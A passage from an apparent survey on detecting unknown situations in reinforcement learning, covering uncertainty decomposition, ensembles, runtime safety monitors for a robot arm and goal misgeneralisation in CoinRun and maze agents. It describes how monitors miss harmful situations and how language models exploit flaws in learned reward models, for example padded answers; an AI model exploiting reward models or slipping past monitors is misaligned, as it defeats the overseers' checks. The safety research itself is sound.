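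The split has drawn much criticism, and the table shows one problem with it. The ramp gets 0.601 bits of aleatoric uncertainty although the robot has never slipped there. If the ramp is perfectly safe, its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The estimate is an average over slip rates that the robot has not yet ruled out, so it also reflects a lack of data.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof by Wimmer and colleagues (2023) that mutual information is not at its highest under complete ignorance. Before visiting a cell, a robot that treats all slip rates as equally plausible has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.28 bits by this measure. A robot that knows the cell either always or never causes a slip has 1 bit, although it has ruled out every rate in between. These figures are defensible if mutual information measures what the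 agent is about to learn, since the second robot would learn more from its next visit, but that is not quite the same as how little the agent knows. The same paper cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become nearly random when the data contain substantial aleatoric uncertainty.

A more recent criticism concerns small ensembles. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that $N$ predictions cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The impossible combinations all have an aleatoric part of at most $\log(2)/N$, which is 0.2 bits for five networks. (They prove the exact boundary for two possible outcomes and conjecture it for more.) Suppose four networks give a slip a probability of 0 and the fifth gives it 10%. The aleatoric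 part is 0.094 bits and the epistemic part is 0.048 bits. No other five predictions with the same total uncertainty can have a larger epistemic part, so when networks are this confident, the aleatoric part is always larger than the epistemic part, whatever the true source of the uncertainty.

Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters, leaving three classes out of training as the unknown. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Aleatoric uncertainty often detected the unknown classes better than epistemic uncertainty did, which should not happen if the split works as intended. Larger ensembles raised the epistemic share and improved detection. Kirsch (2025), whose work they summarise, suggests that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so separately trained copies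 make more similar predictions.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a partial answer. It proves that if a model satisfies a stronger form of calibration, its aleatoric estimate equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty over a group of inputs. An engineer would have to establish that calibration on data from some distribution, and it could still fail on a wet floor if the data didn't include one.

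### Predict accurately or answer "I don't know"

Instead of measuring uncertainty, one can require the learner to admit it. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a framework, KWIK for short, with these rules:

1. The environment chooses an input, which may be the worst possible one for the learner.
2. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
3. Every prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. A single bad one makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of a failed run must be at most $\delta$.
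4. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the output, possibly with noise.

The total number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound. Without the bound, a learner could meet the other rules by never predicting anything. To learn the probability of a single event, such as a slip, the bound is

$$B(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this gives 185, the same number of trials Hoeffding's inequality required for that accuracy. Li, Littman and Walsh note that algorithms like R-max do this separately for each transition probability.

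Their more interesting examples involve learners that do not treat each input separately. How often such a learner must answer "I don't know" depends on its hypothesis class, the set of rules it considers possible. In one example, a bar has $n$ regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. The learner must predict whether a fight will break out in a given group. A learner that memorises each group may have to answer "I don't know" $2^n$ times, or 1,024 times for ten customers. With ten customers, a learner that knows the form of the rule has only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker to consider, and it eliminates at least one pair each time it answers "I don't know".

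An input can count as known even if the agent has never encountered it. In another of their examples, the cost of each stretch of a route is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent doesn't know the weights. It has found that a stretch with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. By subtracting, it can work out that a stretch with [0, 1, 1] costs 2, although it has never travelled one. The cost of a stretch with [0, 0, 1] doesn't follow from the data, so the agent answers "I don't know".

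Whether the ramp counts as unknown also depends on the hypothesis class. If the robot assumes that each cell has its own slip rate, the standard deviation for the ramp is 0.163 after 3 visits. If it assumes instead that the whole floor has one slip rate, and the log of 10,000 steps contains no slips, the standard deviation is 0.0001 everywhere. The robot is then nearly certain of the ramp's slip rate, although almost all of its evidence comes from cells that aren't ramps.

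The framework does not guard against choosing a hypothesis class that excludes the true rule. Li, Littman and Walsh assume that the class contains the rule, and leave the case where it doesn't as an open problem. In that case they still require the number of "I don't know" answers to stay within the bound, but the predictions need not be accurate. A learner with the wrong class can therefore stop answering "I don't know" and start making confident errors.

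Refusing to guess can also make learning much slower. For one class of logical rules with $n$ variables, a learner that may guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes before it finds the rule. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" a number of times that grows as $2^{n/2}$. With 40 variables, a robot that stops each time it gives this answer could stop on the order of a million times.

### Uncertainty that hides part of the task

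*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent's uncertainty is more than a reason to raise an alarm, because it also changes which actions are best. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that marks the right one. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to use the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better.

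The map contains everything the robot needs, so in the ordinary sense the task is fully observable. The robot just hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read them all, and for this robot the otters' location is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, chance selects one MDP from the posterior. It stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent observes the state but not which MDP it is in. If nature really draws the true MDP from the agent's prior, a policy's expected return in a new environment equals its return in this artificial problem:

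$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big].$$

The best policy for such a problem usually has a memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which MDP the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game where an agent guesses the label of an image and loses 1 point for each wrong guess until it gets the label right. Suppose the posterior probability is 0.7 that the image shows a coat and 0.3 that it shows a dress. An agent that always guesses the more likely label will never label a dress correctly. An agent that remembers its first guess can switch to "dress" if "coat" is wrong, and loses 0.3 points on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, and loses 0.92 points on average.

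Standard training produces the agent that repeats itself, because one fixed answer per image is optimal on the training set. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in one of the plausible MDPs can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combination of all four. It beat a standard algorithm, PPO, on new levels of three video games and matched it on a fourth. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation of a posterior.

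The warehouse robot's 3 uneventful visits to the ramp are compatible with both a sound ramp and one with a loose plate. If a wheel spins at the foot of the ramp, that is evidence for the loose plate. A policy with memory could then slow down for the rest of the climb, whereas one without memory would carry on as soon as its input looked normal again.

### Dropout, ensembles and random priors

No one can compute the exact posterior for a neural network of useful size, so detectors approximate it. The usual method is to obtain $K$ estimates of the value, $Q_1, \dots, Q_K$, and use their variance as the score:

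$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a)^2 - \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a)\right)^{2}.$$

The methods differ in where the estimates come from. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and randomly switches off some of its units for each estimate. An ensemble uses several networks with different starting weights, and a bootstrapped ensemble, like the one in PEDM, also trains each member on its own random part of the data. If a member receives each logged step with probability 0.2, it has a 51% chance of receiving none of the robot's 3 visits to the ramp, but it will receive about 80 of the 400 visits to an ordinary cell. The members' estimates are therefore more likely to agree for the cell than for the ramp.

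Even so, networks that start out similar may agree far from the data by accident. Randomised priors are meant to prevent this by adding the output of a fixed random network to each ensemble member's output. Each member learns to cancel this random part where it has data. Training doesn't force it to do so elsewhere, so members with different random parts continue to disagree there.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods in a simulated 12 by 4 grid. The agent learned to travel from the left half through a gap in a wall to a goal in the right half. The researchers then swapped the start and the goal. With bootstrapped ensembles of ten, uncertainty fell during training, as it should when the agent gathers data, and was higher in the swapped version throughout training. With dropout, uncertainty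 neither reliably fell nor reliably stayed higher in the swapped version, and at some points in training it was higher in the familiar version.

In a follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) turned the score into a detector called UBOOD. It raises an alarm when the variance is more than one standard deviation above the training average. They tested it by moving the start and goal in the grid, and the landing pad in the spacecraft simulation LunarLander, by increasing amounts. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unknown steps that UBOOD detected.

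| Method | F1 in the grid | F1 in LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensembles | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensembles scored higher as the change grew. The low end of their range is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that raises an alarm at every step has an F1 of 0.667 if half the steps are unknown. A larger limitation is that the tasks were deterministic, so they could not test the reason for using epistemic uncertainty, which is that it excludes randomness.

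Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) judged ensembles less favourably in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. They specified that epistemic uncertainty should fall during training and be higher in environments very different from the training environment. They also specified that agents that choose actions by sampling from epistemic uncertainty should learn faster and generalise better than agents that sample from aleatoric uncertainty. They then tested four methods on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. To simulate an unknown situation, they replaced every state with random noise.

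Dropout and ensembles both detected the noise poorly. Two other methods did well. In deep kernel learning, a network converts the state into features, and a Gaussian process predicts the value from them, with a variance that grows away from the training data. The other method, PostNet, fits a density to the features and converts it into an amount of evidence $n$, which determines how far to trust the learned estimate $\chi$:

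$$\chi_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}.$$

With $n_{\text{prior}} = 1$, the prior has a weight of 25% when $n$ is 3 and 0.25% when $n$ is 400. PostNet was the only one of the four whose uncertainty fell during training. Its success is partly due to the density criterion, which it applies to learned features instead of raw inputs. Deep kernel learning also depends on a measure of similarity.

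Ensembles did well for Sedlmeier and badly for Charpentier, but their experiments differ in the kind of ensemble, the tasks and the kind of unknown, so comparing them cannot show why. Results in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) suggest that the task alone can reverse the ranking. With altered physics, the ensemble's best AUROC on CartPole was 0.993, against 0.780 for dropout. On a pendulum, dropout did better, with a best of 0.727 against the ensemble's 0.619. All four figures are the best over many altered versions, so they overstate the typical performance of both methods.

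### Models that agree and are wrong

The main objection to the epistemic criterion is that the uncertainty comes from the same model whose errors it is supposed to reveal. In event C, the robot still relies on 400 dry visits, so its standard deviation for the wet cell is 0.0025, and the members of an ensemble trained on the same log would all predict that the cell is safe. This is also why UBOOD did so badly on changed physics in the comparison by Prashant and colleagues.

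Members of an ensemble can also share a false assumption. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from speed $v$. Suppose the log covers speeds evenly between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, and every member fits a straight line. With enough data, they will all predict a stopping distance of about 2.0 metres at 3 metres per second, but the true distance is 4.5 metres. The variance between members is close to zero, and more data from the same range of speeds would reduce it further.

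The model also determines which uncertainty counts as reducible. Sedlmeier and colleagues give the example of predicting how far cars travel in a given time without measuring their speed. The variation looks random, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it, but a speed sensor would. The cell with 200 slips in 400 visits may be similar. If all the slips happened on mornings after cleaning, a moisture sensor would split the cell into two predictable situations, wet and dry.

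Li and colleagues, whose 2025 paper also criticised density models, object more broadly that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its labels is correct, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. A program trained to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, because its training did not require it to learn what sets dogs apart. In their tests on photographs, when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on the classifier's uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Conversely, familiar images that showed several objects had high uncertainty, because more than one label was right.

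They argue that the objection also applies to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data, the posterior shrinks to a single model and epistemic uncertainty disappears, yet inputs from other distributions still exist. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate posterior over the last layer. Detection worsened as the training set grew, until it was nearly the same as with no posterior.

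This argument is strong against models in which a few shared parameters determine every prediction, but weaker against more flexible ones. If a robot assigns each cell its own slip rate, its standard deviation on the ramp will still be 0.163 after a billion drives over flat floor. It is also debatable whether a monitor should be checking distributions at all. If the aim is to know whether the agent can predict the consequences of its actions, uncertainty about those consequences is at least the right thing to measure. Li and colleagues themselves write that many applications need models that cope with mild changes more than they need detectors for those changes.

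Neither reply resolves the example of the dog and the truck, though. A value network trained on flat floor may never have learned a feature for slope. Its later layers would then receive the same input for the ramp as for the floor at its foot, so no posterior over those layers could tell the two apart.

### New features that do not affect the decision

One clear advantage of the epistemic criterion over counts and densities is that it can discount a feature that had no effect on past results. In event A, a count that includes colour makes the repainted cell unknown, and a density over camera images may do so too. But if the robot trained on floors of many colours and its results never depended on them, every model that fits the log will make predictions that don't depend on colour. The models will then agree about the new paint, and the cell will be known. If all the training floors were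 grey, the log contains no evidence about whether colour matters. Members of an ensemble may then make different predictions for the new paint and raise an alarm, which is reasonable because the robot hasn't learned that paint is harmless.

Learning to ignore a feature can also hide a danger. A robot that has learned to ignore colour will also ignore the yellow sheen of spilled oil if no floor in training was oily. The models all treat colour as irrelevant, which was correct for every floor in the training data.

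### Learned reward models

At the dock edge (event D), 500 penalties have made the robot certain that the edge is bad, so D is known. In event E, the designers have moved the delivery bay, and the robot is equally certain about a reward that no longer applies. An agent would have reason to doubt its reward only if it treated the reward as learned from limited evidence.

Language models often train on exactly this kind of reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. In the usual form, the probability that they prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

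$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. As it changes, it writes answers unlike any that people compared, and it tends to settle on those that the reward model overrates, much as an offline agent does with unsupported actions. A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for departing from the probabilities it started with, which is a density constraint.

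The epistemic alternative trains several reward models and penalises disagreement between them:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = \bar{r}(y) - \lambda\,\sigma_r(y),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is their average score, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The preference formula depends only on differences, so each model's scores can be shifted by any constant without changing its predictions. Before comparing models, the developers have to subtract each one's score for a common reference answer, or they will measure disagreement that means nothing.

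Suppose five models give an ordinary answer scores between 5.8 and 6.2, and a strange one scores of 2, 5, 8, 9 and 11. The strange answer has the higher average, 7 against 6. With $\lambda = 1$, its cautious score is 3.8, while the ordinary answer's is 5.9, so training no longer favours the strange one. But if the raters tended to prefer longer answers, all five models may have learned that length is good. They will then give similarly high scores to an answer padded to ten times its useful length, and the penalty will barely lower its score.

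## Deciding which unknown situations matter for safety

The novelty, density, epistemic and transition criteria all compare a situation with what the agent has learned, and none of them depends on harm. Safety engineers, by contrast, define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. The repainted cell (event A) has zero severity, so it carries no risk, however unfamiliar it is.

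### Known and hazardous in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is a safety standard for road vehicles. It covers harm that occurs without any defect, because a system that works as designed is still not good enough for its task. The standard divides scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers need do nothing more | Engineers change the design or restrict its use |
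| Unknown | Harmless, although nobody has checked | Engineers search for these scenarios so that they become known |

No search finds every unknown hazard, so engineers must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Haider and colleagues note that the standard is vague about how to find these hazards and about what risk is acceptable for a particular machine learning method. ISO/PAS 8800, which was still in development when they wrote and came out in December 2024, aims to apply the same principles to machine learning systems.

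In this division, "known" means known to the engineers, whereas the four criteria concern what is known to the agent. These can differ, as with the ramp (event B), which the engineers know about because it is on the building plan, but which the robot has visited only 3 times. Haider and colleagues use both meanings, describing unknown hazards in one place as conditions that nobody considered during design and in another as scenarios that did not occur during training. A monitor on the agent can find only the scenarios that did not occur during training.

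### A robot arm in five changed environments

Haider and colleagues measured how often an unknown situation leads to harm, using the simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it. At each step, the policy receives 25 numbers that describe the gripper, the box and the goal, and outputs four that control the gripper. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres above it. After 3 million steps of training, the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes, and none was critical.

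They then ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes in each of five changed environments. The last two columns of the table come from a search for the latest moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the fall.

| Environment | Successes | Critical episodes | Avoidable by stopping | Average steps of warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
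| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box moving sideways | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

Nothing dangerous happened in 302 of the 500 changed episodes. Success at the task was also a poor guide to safety. With the heavy box, the policy failed 18 times, but 30 episodes were critical. In at least 12 of the critical episodes, therefore, the arm dropped the box dangerously and still got it to the goal.

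Haider and colleagues ran their three detectors on these episodes. Each detector (state distance, a recurrent network and PEDM) is based on a different definition of the unknown. They first used the usual evaluation, which labels every step in a changed environment as unknown and every step in the normal one as known. The mean AUROCs were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, so the choice of definition seemed to make little difference.

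These labels don't account for harm, and they also include steps at which the detector has nothing to detect. For example, a heavy box looks like any other until the arm touches it. If 44% of the steps came before contact, a detector that guessed at random on those steps and was perfect afterwards would have an AUROC of 0.78, which is what PEDM scored on the heavy box.

### Alarms that come in time

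An alarm is useless if it comes after the box has fallen, so Haider and colleagues measured the buffer time, the number of steps between the alarm and the critical event. They set each threshold so that 99% of normal validation data counted as known. State distance and the recurrent network had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 with the sphere, but they often raised the alarm only after the sphere had fallen.

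Even an alarm before the fall can be too late. To find the last step at which harm was still avoidable, Haider and colleagues replayed every critical episode:

1. Restart the episode from exactly the same initial conditions, and let the policy act until one step before the critical event.
2. Switch to the fallback policy, which stops all the arm's motors, and check whether the critical event still happens.
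3. If it does, restart and switch one step earlier. Repeat until the fallback prevents the event.

Suppose the box falls at step 30, and step 17 is the last step at which stopping the arm helps. An alarm at step 15 then counts as a detection, but an alarm at step 20 counts as a miss, even though it comes 10 steps before the fall.

This procedure ends its search at the first success and never tries earlier steps, so it assumes that if stopping at step 17 works, stopping earlier works too. That seems reasonable for a box at rest but doubtful for a moving one, because an arm that stops too early may never catch it.

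In the next table, the first number in each cell is the share of critical episodes with an alarm in time, and the second is the false-positive rate. Haider and colleagues describe this rate only briefly, but judging by the figures, it appears to be the share of uncritical episodes in the same changed environment that had an alarm.

| Environment | State distance | Recurrent network | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
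| Large box | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.58 / 0.97 | 0.69 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.52 |
| Moving box | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.81 |

The three definitions no longer look equivalent. PEDM did best on the large box, the heavy box and the sphere, where the change affects how the object responds to the gripper. State distance did best when the box started in an unusual place. The recurrent network did best on the moving box, but only narrowly, with 22 episodes to PEDM's 20.

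The detection rates understate how well the detectors performed. They correspond to whole numbers of episodes only if the divisor is all critical episodes, including those that stopping the arm could not have prevented. With that divisor, even a perfect detector would average only 0.84. Among avoidable events, state distance gave an alarm in time for 60%, the recurrent network for 72% and PEDM for 81%.

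The moving box accounts for most of this difference, because only 27 of its 68 critical events were avoidable. Haider and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the fallback stops the arm and not the box. At 0.25 metres per second, a box that starts 40 centimetres from the edge of the table will fall off after 1.6 seconds, whatever the detector does. A fallback that blocked the box with the gripper might have prevented more of these falls, so whether an event is avoidable depends on the fallback as well as the situation.

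The false-positive rates are the more serious problem. All three detectors raised an alarm in every one of the 32 moving-box episodes that were not critical. Something had changed in each of these episodes, so the alarms were false only as predictions of harm. The detection rate was higher than the false-positive rate in only two of the fifteen combinations of detector and environment, though the comparison is slightly unfair because only detections have to meet a deadline. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is very sensitive but not very specific, and that it cannot determine whether a situation is a threat.

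It is unclear how far the result extends beyond this task. The researchers chose five severe changes, so the share of harmful episodes can't be used to estimate how often unknown situations cause harm elsewhere. The box near the edge had only 12 critical episodes, and state distance led PEDM there by just two. The experiment also used one trained policy, accurate measurements instead of camera images, and an arm that can usually stop without danger. It does show that detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can differ widely in how many accidents they leave time to prevent.

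### Situations where the model is wrong

The backward search implies a definition of its own: a situation matters if the policy would go on to cause harm and the fallback could still prevent it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, also start from consequences, but they work with image classifiers and use a simpler test. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the inputs on which it is correct:

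$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. Everything else is out-of-model-scope, and a good monitor rejects exactly those inputs. The scope belongs to one model, so retraining changes it even if the data stays the same.

Unlike this definition, one based on the training distribution makes the system reject unfamiliar images that the model classifies correctly, which makes it less useful, and accept familiar images that the model gets wrong, which makes it less safe. It also requires a boundary that nobody knows how to draw. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but these figures don't show at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

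To measure how many errors go uncaught when a detector accepts all familiar images, they simulated a *perfect* OOD detector, using labels for each image's source dataset. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on every pair. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, so that every answer about them was wrong, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The median was lower still for images with changed brightness, blur or deliberate manipulation.

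That share depends on the mix of images. If a classifier is right on 94% of familiar images and sees equal numbers of familiar images and images of new classes, the perfect detector catches about 94% of its errors. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, the same detector catches about 14%, because most of the errors now occur on familiar images. The published figures therefore understate the case against relying on OOD detection in a system that spends nearly all its time in familiar conditions.

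Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor only to training examples that the model gets right, which would help at the dock edge (event D). Engineers usually fit it to all the training data. One network in their study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised the share of errors that a simple monitor caught from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which adopts the same definition, also points out that training data often contains misclassified samples. In the warehouse, engineers could remove the 500 penalised visits to the dock edge before fitting the monitor. The edge would then have no visits and count as unknown. This works only because the designers had already identified the edge as bad and penalised it.

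The definition suits a monitor's purpose better than distance from the training data does, but no monitor can apply it directly, because a monitor with access to $\Omega(x)$ could replace the model. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe both approaches as ways to evaluate monitors, not to build them. A monitor still has to rely on similarity, density or uncertainty at run time, and engineers check afterwards how many errors it caught. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes the same position on vision-based aircraft landing, where monitors developed for OOD detection remain usable but their score depends on the errors they predict.

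*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) treats an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the features on which its output has been shown to depend. If an image doesn't activate those features, the monitor should discard the output, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This check doesn't require the true answer, so it can be done at run time. It also changes the meaning of "model scope", because an input can be in scope even when the network computes the wrong answer from the right features.

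In reinforcement learning, where actions have no correct labels, a natural substitute is regret. A state $s$ would be out of scope for policy $\pi$ if

$$\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) > \varepsilon,$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. On the wet floor (event C), a policy that slowed down would do better, so the regret is high. But computing it requires the best policy for a wet floor, and anyone who had that would deploy it. Regret also leaves out harm that no policy could prevent. If a box is certain to fall, every policy does equally badly and the regret is zero.

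### Situations where the whole system fails

An error by one component may not matter to the system as a whole. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose camera software fails to detect unfamiliar objects. Missing a distant bird of an unknown species is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree, but a definition based only on the software's errors would treat both misses alike. Sinha and colleagues want engineers to ask whether the complete system, including its planner, other sensors and fallbacks, can still do its job.

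The danger can also depend on how many images in a row the drone gets wrong, rather than on any single image. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second, takes 10 images per second and needs 20 metres to stop. If a tree comes into view 30 metres ahead, the drone can miss it in several images and still stop in time. After 10 consecutive misses, it has used up the spare 10 metres. At half the speed, it could tolerate many more misses. Sinha and colleagues list how many consecutive misses will cause a failure as an open question.

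This definition comes closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it requires the most knowledge in advance. Someone has to define failure and predict how an error will pass through the planner and the controller to cause it. Sinha and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a tested method. Haider and colleagues could apply this kind of definition because they had a simulator that could replay each episode, a short list of harmful outcomes and one fallback. A harm they had not listed, such as the arm striking a person, would not have appeared in their results.

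Consequence-based definitions are therefore most useful before deployment, for choosing among monitors and learning which accidents each one misses. They cannot replace the other criteria while the robot is running.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A policy can perform well throughout training and still have learned something other than what its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

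The agent had received reward only for getting the coin, but "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of what the agent does. One assumes that it is pursuing some reward, and the other that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and the explanation with a goal makes its behaviour more probable:

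$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

on average over its runs $\tau$. A robot that drives in circles on an unfamiliar floor has lost its skill. One that drives smoothly to the wrong place has kept it, and could do more damage.

An agent that runs right in CoinRun will often hit the coin by accident, so success rates need careful interpretation. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the normally trained agent did only 3.63% better. A success rate near 60% is therefore little evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, though it could be mistaken for partial understanding of the task.

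The four criteria may all miss a moved coin. A transition detector has no basis for flagging it, because the physics is unchanged. A visit count based on the agent's own position would treat the middle of the level as familiar. A density or distance measure over whole images might register the coin, but only as a few pixels in a game where every level looks different. Uncertainty about value is also a poor guide, since Langosco and colleagues found that the value network had learned a different wrong goal from the network that chooses actions. Even so, they describe the moved-coin levels as out-of-distribution, as those levels would be under a definition that includes the coin's position. CoinRun is therefore not a pure example of a familiar situation that turns out to be harmful.

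In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how often training must include situations where the wrong goal fails. In their mazes, a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. They put the cheese elsewhere in some of the training mazes, so that "go to the corner" sometimes failed. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until around 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar in a second environment, with keys and chests, but in a third, 1% was enough to teach the right goal. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% of such levels greatly improved results in CoinRun.

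This happens because a rare mistake barely lowers the average return. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. Always going to the corner then lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.01. If training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well stop with this policy. At deployment, where the cheese is nearly always away from the corner, the mouse could lose almost all of its return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can exist whenever $\alpha$ is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average return, but they don't prove that training will find it.

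The novelty and density criteria fail in this case even when the state includes the position of the cheese. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of 100,000 training mazes, the mouse meets that situation in 1,000 of them. That is far above the 10 visits that make a situation known in the warehouse example, and 1% is above the density threshold of 0.1%. The situation is therefore known under both criteria, even though the mouse learned the wrong lesson from it.

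They propose changing the training instead of adding a monitor. An adversary selects the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, so mazes that expose the wrong goal become more common as long as the agent gets them wrong. In theory, a policy that nearly minimises its worst regret does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available mazes. The most advanced version worked for every positive $\alpha$ they tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but only when the best possible return was calculated exactly. With an estimate, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The method also depends on the reward being correct in rare cases, which designers may not have thought about.

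Another approach is to predict which goal an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them to find a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, although training had not required consistent preferences. Agents trained on a second goal also still valued features of the first.

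Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a salience, which determines how quickly training attaches value to it. Suppose that, in a simplified version with no prior values, shape has a salience of 2 and colour has a salience of 1. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has $2^2/(2^2+1^2)$, or 80%, of the red cross's value, and a red ring has 20%. An agent would then tend to choose the blue cross over the red ring. Their full model has 57 fitted parameters and covers 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

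Engineers could use a prediction of this kind to choose which wrong goals to test for before deployment, but the evidence comes from small mazes, one kind of network and a single training run per sequence of goals. The saliences may also differ in other settings. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

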